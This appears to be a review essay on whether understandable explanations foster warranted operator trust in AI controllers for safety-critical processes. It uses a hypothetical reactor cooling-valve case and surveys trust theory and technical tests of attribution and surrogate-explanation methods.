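# Understandable explanations and operator trust in safety-critical AI control systems

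## Operators, AI control systems and the purpose of explanations

Operators supervise or run a physical process in real time and are accountable for its safety. They include the shift staff of chemical plants and nuclear reactors, grid dispatchers, ships' officers and air traffic controllers. They have worked with automation for decades, but AI control systems are newer. In these systems, a learned or automatically optimised component, called the model, recommends actions on the process or carries them out. Often nobody, including the system's builders, can briefly say why the model produced a given output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to provide explanations, which are information for a person about why a system produced an output.

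Many engineers and regulators hold that operators can't trust a safety-critical AI control system without explanations they can understand, and that nobody should deploy a system its operators don't trust. Whether this view is right depends on what an operator would do with an explanation and what "trust" means here.

### Two minutes at a reactor

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a chemical plant runs a heat-producing reaction in a stirred tank cooled by water flowing through a surrounding jacket. With too little cooling, the reaction speeds up and produces more heat, which speeds it up further. With too much, the reaction dies down and unreacted material builds up, which can react all at once when the tank warms again. An AI controller sets the cooling valve and has held it near 40% open for weeks. At 03:10 it opens the valve to 65%, although the temperature on the screen has barely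 moved and the operator would have expected 45% at most. The screen offers the operator two buttons, accept and override.

The process determines how long the operator has to decide. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a "last time to decide" for every decision in power grids in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. It is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose that opening the valve to 65% unnecessarily would stop the reaction in five minutes, and that closing it again takes three minutes to affect the tank. The operator then has two minutes to decide whether to close it.

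Several causes could produce what is on the screen. The reaction may be starting to speed up, and the controller may be responding to a combination of readings that no person watches together, in which case overriding it would be dangerous. Alternatively, a temperature sensor may have drifted, or the feed may have changed to a composition that never occurred in training. The valve moves the same way in each case, so the operator has to tell the cases apart or find an action that is safe in all of them.

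### Knowledge of the process and knowledge of the model

The operator brings a great deal of experience to this decision. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of process control rooms, describes the work as monitoring the plant, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and taking control actions, with long periods of only monitoring in the more automated plants. An operator who has done this for ten years knows how slowly the jacket responds and which thermometer reads high after cleaning. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid engineers also draw on experience to find remedies by hand, which they check in a simulator.

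None of this is knowledge of the model. The 65% resulted from the model's training data, architecture and objective, and an operator can rarely access any of them.

The training data matter because a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) points out. The supplier usually holds those data. Even with access, an operator could not read through years of sensor logs to check whether current conditions appear in them.

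The architecture is often a neural network, which uses a large set of numerical weights to turn readings into an output. No single weight represents a condition such as a fouled jacket. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) contrasts such networks with model predictive control, an older method that uses a mathematical model of the plant to plan a series of moves and explicitly accounts for the plant's limits. The network outputs one number, without showing what the next will be or how it relates to the temperature limit.

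The objective is short enough to write on a card, yet operators seldom see it. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller much like the one in the scene: it sets a valve on a stirred tank reactor from the plant's measurements. Reinforcement learning is trial and error against a numerical score, the reward. Here the reward depends on how far the concentration of the reactant lies from its target, and each moment's contribution carries a weight that grows with time:

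w(t) = (exp(αt/T) − 1) / (exp(α) − 1)

T is the length of a training run, and α sets how steeply the weight climbs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If α were 3, an error halfway through the run would count about 18% as much as the same error at the end. This rule therefore penalizes early swings lightly and errors in where the process settles heavily. An operator who knew that might interpret a sudden wide opening quite differently.

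### Systems that advise and systems that act

How much the operator has to decide depends on how much authority the system has. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI systems into levels that also apply well to other industries.

At Level 1 the system advises, and the operator makes the decision and carries out every action. At the reactor, the screen would show a suggested valve setting of 65%, but the valve would stay at 40% until the operator moved it. The operator must judge whether the advice is good enough to act on.

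At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it, can override it at any time and remains accountable. The reactor scene is an example. The operator now has to decide whether to step in, and doing nothing means accepting the system's action.

At Level 3 the system has full authority. In one variant, a person monitors it remotely and overrides it when necessary, so they must first notice that something needs attention. In the other, no operator takes part, and the human decisions are made by whoever sets the system's limits and switches it on. Mussi and colleagues describe railway operators exploring a setup close to the first variant, with the system rescheduling trains by itself and supervisors reviewing its performance and adjusting settings such as delay thresholds. The 2024 paper left detailed guidance on Level 3 and on reinforcement learning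 for later. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue covering both for comment.

### Trust, reliance and the quality of an explanation

Trust is an attitude in which the operator expects the system to help achieve the goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the operator does, whether that is accepting, checking, overriding or switching off. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex for people to understand completely, as it is for the operator at 03:10. Workload and site procedures also affect reliance. An operator with thirty alarms on the screen may accept the 65% despite distrusting the controller, because there is no time to check. Another may trust the controller and still run the valve by hand during start-up because the site's procedure requires it.

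Trustworthiness is a property of the system, but definitions differ on whether it also depends on the observer. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as trustworthy with respect to a "contract", some stated thing it should do, if it is capable of keeping that contract. A controller might be trustworthy for holding the tank within ten degrees on the usual feed but not on a new one. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as trustworthy to a person if it works properly in the context and the person would be justified in believing so. In its example, a new cancer-detection system is trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist with no insight into it. Under the second definition, a good explanation can make the reactor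 controller more trustworthy to the operator without any change to the controller, whereas under the first it mostly helps the operator see a capability that was already there.

People's trust in a system does not always match its trustworthiness. Kästner and colleagues describe a judge who puts great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver who distrusts a navigation system despite knowing that it works reliably.

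Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes it as a state without misuse or disuse. In a control room, misuse is over-reliance, or accepting wrong outputs, and disuse is under-reliance, or rejecting right ones. Trust can be calibrated without an explanation. An operator who has watched the controller through two hundred feed changes may know that it performs well in steady running and poorly for an hour after a change, without knowing why.

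Trust can also be calibrated by luck, so Jacovi and colleagues add the concept of warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. A user who trusts a good model because its interface looks polished has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. To test whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring it, changing how well the model works, and measuring it again. If the trust does not change, it was unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction between appropriate and warranted trust. In a plant, the distinction matters when a sensor fails or a software update goes wrong, because an operator who trusts the system for how its screen looks will go on trusting it as before.

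An explanation's understandability is how far the intended reader can grasp it and use it in the time available. Its faithfulness is how far it matches what actually determined the output. The explanation "More cooling because the temperature is rising" is easy to understand, but if the output depended on a flow reading from the feed pump, it is unfaithful and will lead the operator to check the wrong instrument. A full printout of the network's weights is perfectly faithful, but an operator could not use it in the time available.

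Real explanations mostly fall between these extremes. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), data scientists can interpret the results of the usual methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, but factory operators can rarely act on them. In one of its examples, a system for monitoring workers' fatigue, the explanation method identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, but the dashboard could not turn such readings into an instruction for a workstation.

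Faithfulness is harder to define for a controller than for a system that only classifies images, because each action changes the process and so changes the next input. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) therefore requires a simplified model that explains a controller to approximate the controller's outputs and to produce a similar response from the plant when put in the controller's place. An explanation that meets both requirements may still be wrong about the reactor. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation* (2026) warns that contribution scores describe associations in the model and are not guaranteed to agree with its inner workings or with the physics of the plant. An operator who knows the physics may notice when an explanation contradicts it, but cannot tell from the control room whether the explanation matches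 the model's inner workings. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) observes that anyone who uses an explanation is therefore still trusting the developer that it represents how the system operates.

### Who an explanation is for

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. At the reactor, the timing requirement rules out most of what an engineer would want to show.

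The agency then divides explainability by reader. Operational explainability serves end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Development explainability, which EASA extends to the period after operation, serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. The two groups want different things from the same event, as the reactor shows (the times are only indicative):

| Reader | Question about the 65% opening | Time available | What helps |
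|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Should it stand? | Two minutes | The readings behind it, the temperature to expect next, a warning if conditions lie outside the tested range |
| Developer | What in the model or its data produced it, and does that need fixing? | Days or weeks | The model's internals, regions where it performs badly, signs of bias in the data |
| Regulator | Is the controller acceptable across its whole permitted range? | Months, before approval | Links between inputs and outputs, known limits, test results |
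| Accident investigator | What did the controller and the operator each do, and in what order? | Months, afterwards | A timed record of inputs, outputs and the operator's actions |

*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar split in the research literature. In the 48 articles reviewed in depth, developers needed information about the model's internal operations, while end users needed information about its results or behaviour.

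Revealing a model's internal processes does not by itself help the operator. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), a study of air traffic controllers, calls this "transparency" and distinguishes it from understandability using the example of a tool that detects conflicts between aircraft. The tool could reveal a neural network too complex for any controller to follow. It could also keep its logic hidden and report that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes, which a controller understands at once. Research on control rooms often uses "transparency" more broadly, to mean showing operators what the automation is doing, why, and with what limits. This broader kind of transparency is much closer to what the operator in the table needs.

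### The claim to be tested

Operators are responsible for the process an AI system controls, and they have to accept or override the outputs of a model they cannot inspect. An explanation they can understand gives them grounds for that choice. Without such grounds, they will accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues that operators will disable a system they do not trust, which makes explainability a prerequisite for adoption in buildings.

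Kästner and colleagues use the term Explainability-Trust Hypothesis for the general idea that explainability is a suitable means of fostering trust. They quote a dozen publications that assert some form of it, but they doubt it themselves. An explanation may not increase trust if the person already trusts the system completely or if the explanation is too technical to use. It may also reduce trust by revealing a fault. At the reactor, that would be a success, since an operator who learns that the 65% came from a drifting sensor ought to override it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes showing people when not to trust an output as a second use of explanations, which researchers studying trust tend to overlook.

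The claim worth testing therefore has two parts. The first is that understandable explanations produce warranted trust, not just more trust, so that operators' trust rises and falls with how well the controller works. The second is that safe deployment depends on warranted trust, so that thorough testing, hard limits on the valve and a long record of good service could not replace it.

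## The theoretical case for and against explaining the model to operators

The case for explaining the model is that operators are responsible for the process but can't inspect the model, so they need grounds for accepting or overriding each output. A good track record isn't enough, because a controller that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong in a particular case. If operators know the reasons behind an output, they can accept it when the reasons are sound and override it when they aren't, and how much they rely on the system will depend on how well it is working.

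This argument's weak step is assuming that operators who need grounds for a decision also need the model's reasons. At the reactor, a second thermometer that disagreed with the first would be a good ground for overriding the 65% opening, but it wouldn't show how the controller chose that setting. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for any property or behavior of an AI system that raises or lowers a user's trust. Explanations are one of several kinds. In Israelsen's example, an unmanned ground vehicle tries to leave a road network while evading a pursuer. The human operator doesn't know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, but would benefit from knowing its level of confidence that it will escape. That figure doesn't explain the choice of route, but it may be all the operator needs to approve or reject the plan.

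Understanding an output also does not by itself determine whether an operator will rely on it. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that there is no simple correlation between explanation and trust. Trusting an output involves deciding to act on it, and people with different goals, resources and tolerance for risk will make different decisions from the same information. Two operators may understand the 65% opening equally well and still disagree about it because one of them lost a batch last month.

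### What trust can rest on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in automation into three bases. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past reliability. At the reactor, this includes the operator's memory of two hundred feed changes. *Process* is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, which includes what readings the controller weighs and how. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended, which includes the fact that engineers built the controller for steady production and not for start-up.

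Explaining the model mostly adds process information, and people can trust a system without much of it. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a written description of the automation's purpose began with high trust based on that purpose, before they had seen much of its performance. But trust tends to be more fragile when it rests on a single basis than when it rests on several. People also reason from one basis to another. For example, an operator who believes that the controller is only for steady running will be uneasy if it makes large moves during start-up.

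Process information has a particular advantage when conditions change. Lee and See say that appropriate trust needs *resolution* and *specificity* as well as good calibration on average. Resolution means that trust distinguishes finely between levels of capability, and specificity means that it attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator who learns that tonight's output depends heavily on a flow meter that a technician replaced this afternoon has a reason to trust the controller less than last night, which the controller's long-run record alone would not provide. This is probably the best theoretical argument for explaining individual outputs.

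Explanations might also help operators regain trust in a controller they have switched off. Operators who distrust a controller switch it off and then can't observe how it behaves, so their trust has no chance to recover. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust doesn't fully return after an automatic controller becomes more reliable. While the operator ran the valve by hand, a screen showing what the controller would have done, and why, would supply some of the missing information.

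On the other hand, reasoning is only one way trust forms. In Lee and See's account, people also judge by analogy, using reputation, rules and categories, and they respond emotionally, with emotion influencing reasoning more than the reverse. A written reason for each output wouldn't replace the sensory cues that some operators relied on before computerization. Lee and See quote an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the color of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable after losing those cues.

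Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also raise the possibility of giving up some capability to get it. If overall performance depends on appropriate trust, a simpler, less capable controller may sometimes be better than a complex one that nobody can follow.

### Why 65% rather than 45%?

An explanation is useful only if it answers the question the operator has. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation. A central finding is that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls the event the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*.

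The operator at 03:10 expected 45% at most, so a good answer would explain why the setting is 65% rather than 45%. An example is "The feed flow has also risen. At the usual flow, the setting would be 45%." The answer "Because the temperature is rising" doesn't help, since a slight rise would explain 45% just as well. Miller gives an everyday example in which Elizabeth opens the door because she is hot. That explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

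The operator might have a different foil in mind. If they ask "Why 65% now, when it was 40% ten minutes ago?", the answer is whatever changed in those ten minutes. They might instead ask "Why 65% on this tank, when the identical tank next to it is at 40%?" Then the explanation has to identify a difference between the tanks, which might be a fouled cooling jacket.

Contrastive explanations suit people who are short of time. Such an explanation only has to cover the difference between two cases, so it can be complete without the explainer listing, or even knowing, every cause. Miller also reports that people rarely expect the full cause of an event, and that they find statistics unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with them. An operator told that "the valve opened this far in 93% of similar cases" would learn little about why it did so.

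People often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask why the system did something, so the system has to ask for it or guess. Guessing may be easier in a control room than elsewhere, because the plant's written procedures, or the older controller that the AI replaced, often indicate the setting an experienced operator would expect. But if the system guesses wrong, it gives a true explanation that doesn't answer the operator's question.

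Miller also points out that the explainer and the listener may have different goals. If the goal is to generate trust, persuading the listener that a decision is correct could matter more than conveying its true cause, and an explanation that is less likely to be true but more convincing might do better. This would be dangerous in a control room, because a convincing but false reason for the 65% opening would remove the doubt that might otherwise have led the operator to check the sensor.

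### How an explanation can raise trust and do harm

The value of an explanation depends on how it changes the operator's decisions. It is worth having only if it leads operators to accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting too many more right ones, or to accept more right outputs without accepting too many more wrong ones. The following invented numbers illustrate this tradeoff.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 of them are right. Without explanations, operators accept 90% of the right ones (855) and 80% of the wrong ones (40). With explanations, they accept 98% of the right ones (931) and 90% of the wrong ones (45). Trust has gone up, and operators accept 76 more right recommendations and 5 more wrong ones.

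Let *r* be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation divided by the cost of rejecting a right one. The explanations do net harm if 5*r* is greater than 76, which means if accepting a wrong recommendation costs more than 15.2 times as much as rejecting a right one. In general, when explanations increase both kinds of acceptance, the break-even point is:

r* = (p / (1 − p)) × (increase in acceptance of right outputs / increase in acceptance of wrong outputs)

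Here p is the share of outputs that are right. With p at 0.95, the break-even point is 19 × (0.08 / 0.10) = 15.2. If the system were right 99% of the time and operators reacted the same way, the break-even point would be 79.2, because there would be fewer wrong outputs to let through. The same persuasive explanation is therefore less risky on a more accurate system.

With explanations, operators become slightly worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8. A simple count of correct decisions would not show this decline, because the total rises from 865 (855 right recommendations accepted and 10 wrong ones rejected) to 936, which looks like a clear success whatever the value of *r*.

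It is also worth comparing both arrangements with having no human judgment at all, by accepting everything or rejecting everything:

| Arrangement | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations accepted | Cheapest when *r* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 50 | below 3.8 |
| Operators with explanations | 19 | 45 | 3.8 to 15.2 |
| Operators without explanations | 95 | 40 | 15.2 to 21.4 |
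| Reject everything | 950 | 0 | above 21.4 |

With these numbers, explanations are the best choice only when a mistake would do a moderate amount of damage. If mistakes do little damage, the plant should let the system run without explanations. If they do very great damage, it should switch off a system that is wrong one time in twenty.

A different explanation could do far better. If it cut acceptance of wrong recommendations from 80% to 40%, but acceptance of right ones only from 90% to 88%, operators would reject 20 more wrong recommendations and 19 more right ones. The explanation would be worth using whenever *r* was above 0.95. But because it would reduce acceptance overall, a manager who judged it by how often operators agreed with the system would think it had failed.

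The value of *r* can change from one output to the next. If the controller is right to open the cooling valve to 65% and the operator overrides it, the reaction may run away. Rejecting a right output could then do more harm than accepting a wrong one, which would put *r* below 1. If the controller instead proposes closing the valve to 20%, the runaway would come from accepting a wrong output, and *r* might be in the hundreds. A style of explanation that helps with one output could therefore do harm with another.

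### Accuracy without reasons

Some critics of explainability think that operators can do without reasons if tests have shown that the system is accurate. The argument is best known from medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Medicine also shows that a plausible explanation can keep a harmful treatment in use. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. On this view, choosing a model that people can understand over a more accurate one means accepting avoidable deaths.

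In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to the charge that choosing interpretable systems over more accurate black boxes is a "lethal prejudice". They reply, in part, that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to take interpretability seriously. That is a fair point about adoption, but on its own it would justify any explanation that made clinicians comfortable, including a false one.

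Weld and Bansal's *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) gives better reasons to doubt that measured accuracy is enough. The model's objective may leave out something important, the data may lack a relevant variable, or conditions may change after deployment. The paper describes a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers the risk, probably because asthma patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment, which the data didn't record. The model was highly accurate on test data, but it would probably have badly underestimated the risk to an asthma patient who hadn't had that treatment. Researchers spotted the problem because this type of model displays each variable's contribution as a graph.

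However, they spotted it by examining the whole model without time pressure. This is good evidence for explaining a model to developers and process experts before it goes into service, but much weaker evidence for explaining single outputs to an operator with two minutes to decide.

Medicine and process control also differ in what people can test, which matters more to operators. A drug trial can measure results in thousands of patients similar to the next one, although patients in the clinic often differ from those in trials. Engineers can't repeatedly cause runaway reactions in a working plant to test the controller, and simulations of rare events are only as good as their assumptions. The argument from proven accuracy is therefore strong for routine operation but weak for unusual conditions, when operators are most likely to have doubts. Even then, a reliable warning that conditions had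 left the tested range might be more useful than an explanation of how the model reached its output.

### When there is no time to find common ground

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, motivated and communicate perfectly. They model the explainer's knowledge as a network of connected concepts, some of which the listener shares. To explain a new concept, the explainer must find a shared one and build a path from it to the new one. But the explainer doesn't know in advance which concepts are shared, and tries them one at a time.

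In the most favorable version of the model, where every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is:

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

If the explainer knows 300 concepts and the listener shares 10 of them, the search takes about 27 attempts on average. At five seconds per attempt, that is roughly two and a quarter minutes, longer than the operator has at the reactor. With 50 shared concepts, it takes about six attempts, or half a minute.

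Each failed attempt also gives both sides reason to think they share less than they had hoped. Once the expected benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the effort, stopping is rational, even if common ground exists. Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust a system because nobody can explain it to them in time, and that developers should build verifiable track records in specific domains. They regard trust as an inferior substitute, since someone who merely trusts a result can't adapt it to new circumstances. They also worry that AI systems could produce compelling but spurious explanations, which could lead people to stop asking for real ones.

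Explanation takes time, as the formula implies, but much of the search is unnecessary in a control room. Operators at a plant have similar training and use the same names for the same instruments. Designers can spend months learning which concepts the operators share, then write explanations in terms such as feed flow and jacket temperature. A contrastive question narrows the search further because, as Miller notes, a person who supplies a foil shows which part they don't understand. The limit is likely to matter most when the model responds to a pattern that has no name in the control room. The designers' preparation won't help then, and the operator may have to rely on the controller's record or a safe default action.

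### Feeling informed and being informed

People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, and they often realize this only when they try to explain one step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It suggests that an explanation could make operators feel better informed without improving their decisions.

Weld and Bansal mention findings that people are more likely to believe a claim when it comes with an explanation, especially one in the same form as earlier explanations, and that they prefer simple explanations even when a more complex one is more probable. A screen that gave a one-line reason for every valve movement would be well suited to producing both effects. This is one way the hypothetical operators above could come to accept 90% of wrong recommendations instead of 80%.

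The best reply is to measure understanding without relying on self-reports. Weld and Bansal propose that a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in an input would change the output. A trainer could ask the reactor's operators where the controller would set the valve if the feed flow fell by a tenth, then check their answers in a simulator. Operators who get most such questions right have learned something they can use, whether or not they feel confident.

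The questions should cover changes that could happen in the plant, including failed sensors, rather than the model's internals. Páez points out that nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses an opaque model to acquire a computer scientist's expertise.

### The cost of checking

Explanations also take time to read. If a controller makes 1,000 adjustments in a shift and each explanation takes 20 seconds, the operator will spend more than five and a half hours reading. Automation saves very little work over manual control if the operator has to evaluate the reasons for every output.

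But responsible supervision doesn't require checking everything. Lee and See discuss the idea that good monitoring balances the effort of checking against the probability of failure, so it can be right to rely on imperfect automation even though some errors will get through. A check is worth making when q × L > c, where q is the probability that the output is wrong, L is the loss that the check would prevent, and c is the loss from making the check, including from whatever the operator neglects in the meantime.

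Explanations can help by showing where q is high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a screen flags 100 of the 1,000 recommendations because they depend on unusual readings, and that the flags include 40 of the 50 wrong ones. An operator who examined only the flagged cases could catch up to 80% of the errors with a tenth of the effort. The other ten errors would go unchecked, so this works only if their consequences are tolerable or something else, such as an automatic shutdown, guards against them.

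Some decisions leave no time for any check, and Lee and See suggest giving automation the final authority over some of these. When automation has that authority, an explanation can't affect the decision, although it may help the operator with what comes next.

### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Some automation may be better if operators barely notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, point out that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. In control-room research, it usually means *seeing into* the automation, so that operators can see what it is doing and why. In fields such as remote operation, it often means *seeing through* the technology, which works so well that it seems to disappear and the operator feels in direct contact with the task.

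Electronic stability control in cars is a successful example of seeing-through design. It silently compensates for loss of traction during braking and steering, and saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues see little technical basis for showing drivers how it works. A driver in a skid has no decision to make about the system, so the argument that operators need reasons because they are responsible for their decisions doesn't apply.

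They expect operators' understanding of automation in future nuclear plants to fall into three depths:

- **Full comprehension:** operators have a deep functional understanding of the automation's inner workings.
- **Attainable comprehension:** the automation is opaque, but operators have the means to develop a simplified rationale for what it does.
- **Minimal comprehension:** the automation appears invisible to operators.

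Operators of a single reactor could understand its controls to three different degrees. They may fully understand an old rule that opens the cooling valve by a fixed amount for each degree of temperature. They may give no thought to the small device that holds the valve at the commanded opening. For the AI controller, the realistic aim is as much understanding as operators can attain, perhaps through a display of the readings that mattered most and the temperature to expect in five minutes.

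A simplified rationale will leave things out and may be partly false. Páez argues that this needn't prevent understanding, since scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that are not literally true. For an operator, it matters where the rationale is false. A straight-line approximation of the controller might be accurate enough between 60 and 80 degrees, where the process runs steadily, but badly wrong above 100, where it would mislead the operator at the start of a runaway.

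Skraaning and colleagues warn that a radical seeing-into approach would almost certainly overload operators with information. Requiring full understanding could also exclude the most capable systems, which have tended to be the hardest to understand. They found no guidance on how to choose between the two principles, and no established framework for designing the middle option, which they call "translucent".

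Minimal comprehension is safe only if operators never have to intervene. Designers can wrongly assume this, as Boeing did with the flight-control software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes. Designers who hide a function from a plant's operators must therefore show that the function is safe when its sensors fail, or give operators a way to recognize the failure and take over in time.

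## Technical tests of explanation methods

Before asking whether an explanation helps operators, engineers can check whether it accurately describes the controller. They can do this without human subjects by running the controller thousands of times with altered inputs and comparing its behavior with what the explanation implies.

The methods are easiest to follow on a controller that anyone can read. Suppose the reactor's cooling valve obeys this formula, where T is the tank's temperature in degrees Celsius and P is its pressure in bar:

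valve % = 20 + 2(T − 80) + 5(P − 3)

In normal operation, at 80 degrees and 3 bar, the valve is 20% open. At 90 degrees and 3.4 bar, it opens to 20 + 20 + 2 = 42%. A real AI controller would have many more inputs and no readable formula, but this simple one makes it easy to see where an explanation goes wrong.

Most of the methods are *post-hoc*, meaning that they explain an already trained model that people can't read. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by what they explain: a controller's whole policy (its rule for choosing an action in every situation), a sequence of actions, or a single action. Operators with two minutes to decide mostly need an explanation of a single action.

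### Crediting each input with a share

Feature attribution splits an output into amounts credited to each input. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. For input i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the controller's output when it receives only the inputs in S, with the others held at a baseline. The formula is equivalent to revealing the inputs one at a time, recording how much the output changes when input i is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

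The baseline for the valve is normal running, where the output is 20%. Revealing the temperature first raises the output to 40%, and revealing the pressure then raises it to 42%. In the other order, the output rises from 20% to 22% and then to 42%. Temperature adds 20 points and pressure adds 2 in both orders, so those are their attributions. The order would matter if the formula had an extra term, (T − 80)(P − 3), which is worth 4 points here. The Shapley values would then be 22 and 4, because the method splits the joint effect equally between the two inputs.

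These numbers mean little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline. If the software compared the tank with its state ten minutes ago, when it was at 88 degrees and 3.4 bar, temperature would get +4 and pressure would get 0.

The reader also has to know how the software fills in the inputs it leaves out. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses values that normally accompany the known ones, since arbitrary combinations may never occur in practice. Suppose that in this reactor 90 degrees and 3.4 bar always occur together, and that the average output is 20%. Revealing either reading is then enough to reach 42%, so each gets +11. The controller hasn't changed, but pressure has gone from a minor influence to one equal to temperature. An operator deciding which instrument to check would draw different conclusions from the two explanations, although both are correct by their own definitions.

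Engineers can check an attribution with a deletion test, which replaces an input with its baseline value and measures how much the output changes. Setting the valve's temperature input to 80 lowers the output by 20 points, and setting the pressure input to 3 lowers it by 2. Both changes match the attributions.

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* reports an experiment on a neural network that steers a small wheeled robot around obstacles. The experiment measured the correlation between the attribution each explanation method gave an input and that input's approximate effect on the output. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. Across four obstacle layouts, SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, averaged 0.54 to 0.59. LIME, which fits a straight-line formula to the controller's behavior near one state, averaged 0.45 to 0.52. The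 framework's own method did best, at 0.61 to 0.67, but even a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in the effects. The explanations also covered only how sharply the robot turned, not whether it turned left or right.

Deletion tests can give misleading scores. Setting the temperature to 80 while leaving the pressure at 3.4 bar may describe a state that the plant never enters, where a neural network's output could be almost anything. A low score may therefore reflect unrealistic test inputs more than a bad explanation. If the attribution method and the test use the same baseline, that may account for part of a high score.

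### Imitating the controller with something readable

Another approach is to train a readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate the controller. For the valve, one branch of a decision tree might be "If the temperature is between 87.5 and 92.5 degrees, open to 40%." Operators can follow this without knowing machine learning. But the rule can be wrong by up to five percentage points at 3 bar, and it ignores pressure. Operators need to know how large the errors are and where the rule stops applying.

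The usual test is *fidelity*, the share of states in which the surrogate and the controller choose the same action:

F = (1/N) × (number of the N tested states in which the two agree)

For a valve that can take any position, engineers would measure the average error instead.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be useless. The AI controller in the night-shift example had held its valve near 40% for weeks. A surrogate that always predicted 40% would have matched it almost perfectly, but would have been wrong at the one moment when the operator needed an explanation. Qian and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they trained game-playing systems with three algorithms. In two Atari games, one algorithm produced a player that always took the same action, so every surrogate matched it trivially.

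Their results for a simulated moon landing are more informative, because the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. The table shows how well each surrogate landed the craft when it replaced the original, as a percentage of the original's score:

| Algorithm that trained the original | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
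| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

In the DQN row, the tree agreed with the original controller in 78% of states but scored less than half as well. Logistic regression agreed in only 73% of states but scored almost twice as well as the original, so neither surrogate is a good imitation. A surrogate that lands far better than the controller it is supposed to explain would give operators a false picture of that controller's weaknesses.

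Fidelity does not capture this because it weights every state equally and leaves out what happens next. The experiments on the explainable control framework show the same problem with a controller that balances a pendulum on a moving cart. A single surrogate for all conditions had a typical error of about 103 units of force. Surrogates fitted close to one starting state cut this to 5. But when they took over from the controller, the pendulum's angle strayed from its proper path about as much as with the single surrogate (0.025 against 0.023). Adding data from other conditions raised the force error to 8 units but cut the angle error to 0.003. A small error in one action puts the plant in a slightly different state, and after a few such errors the plant may be outside the region where the surrogate is accurate.

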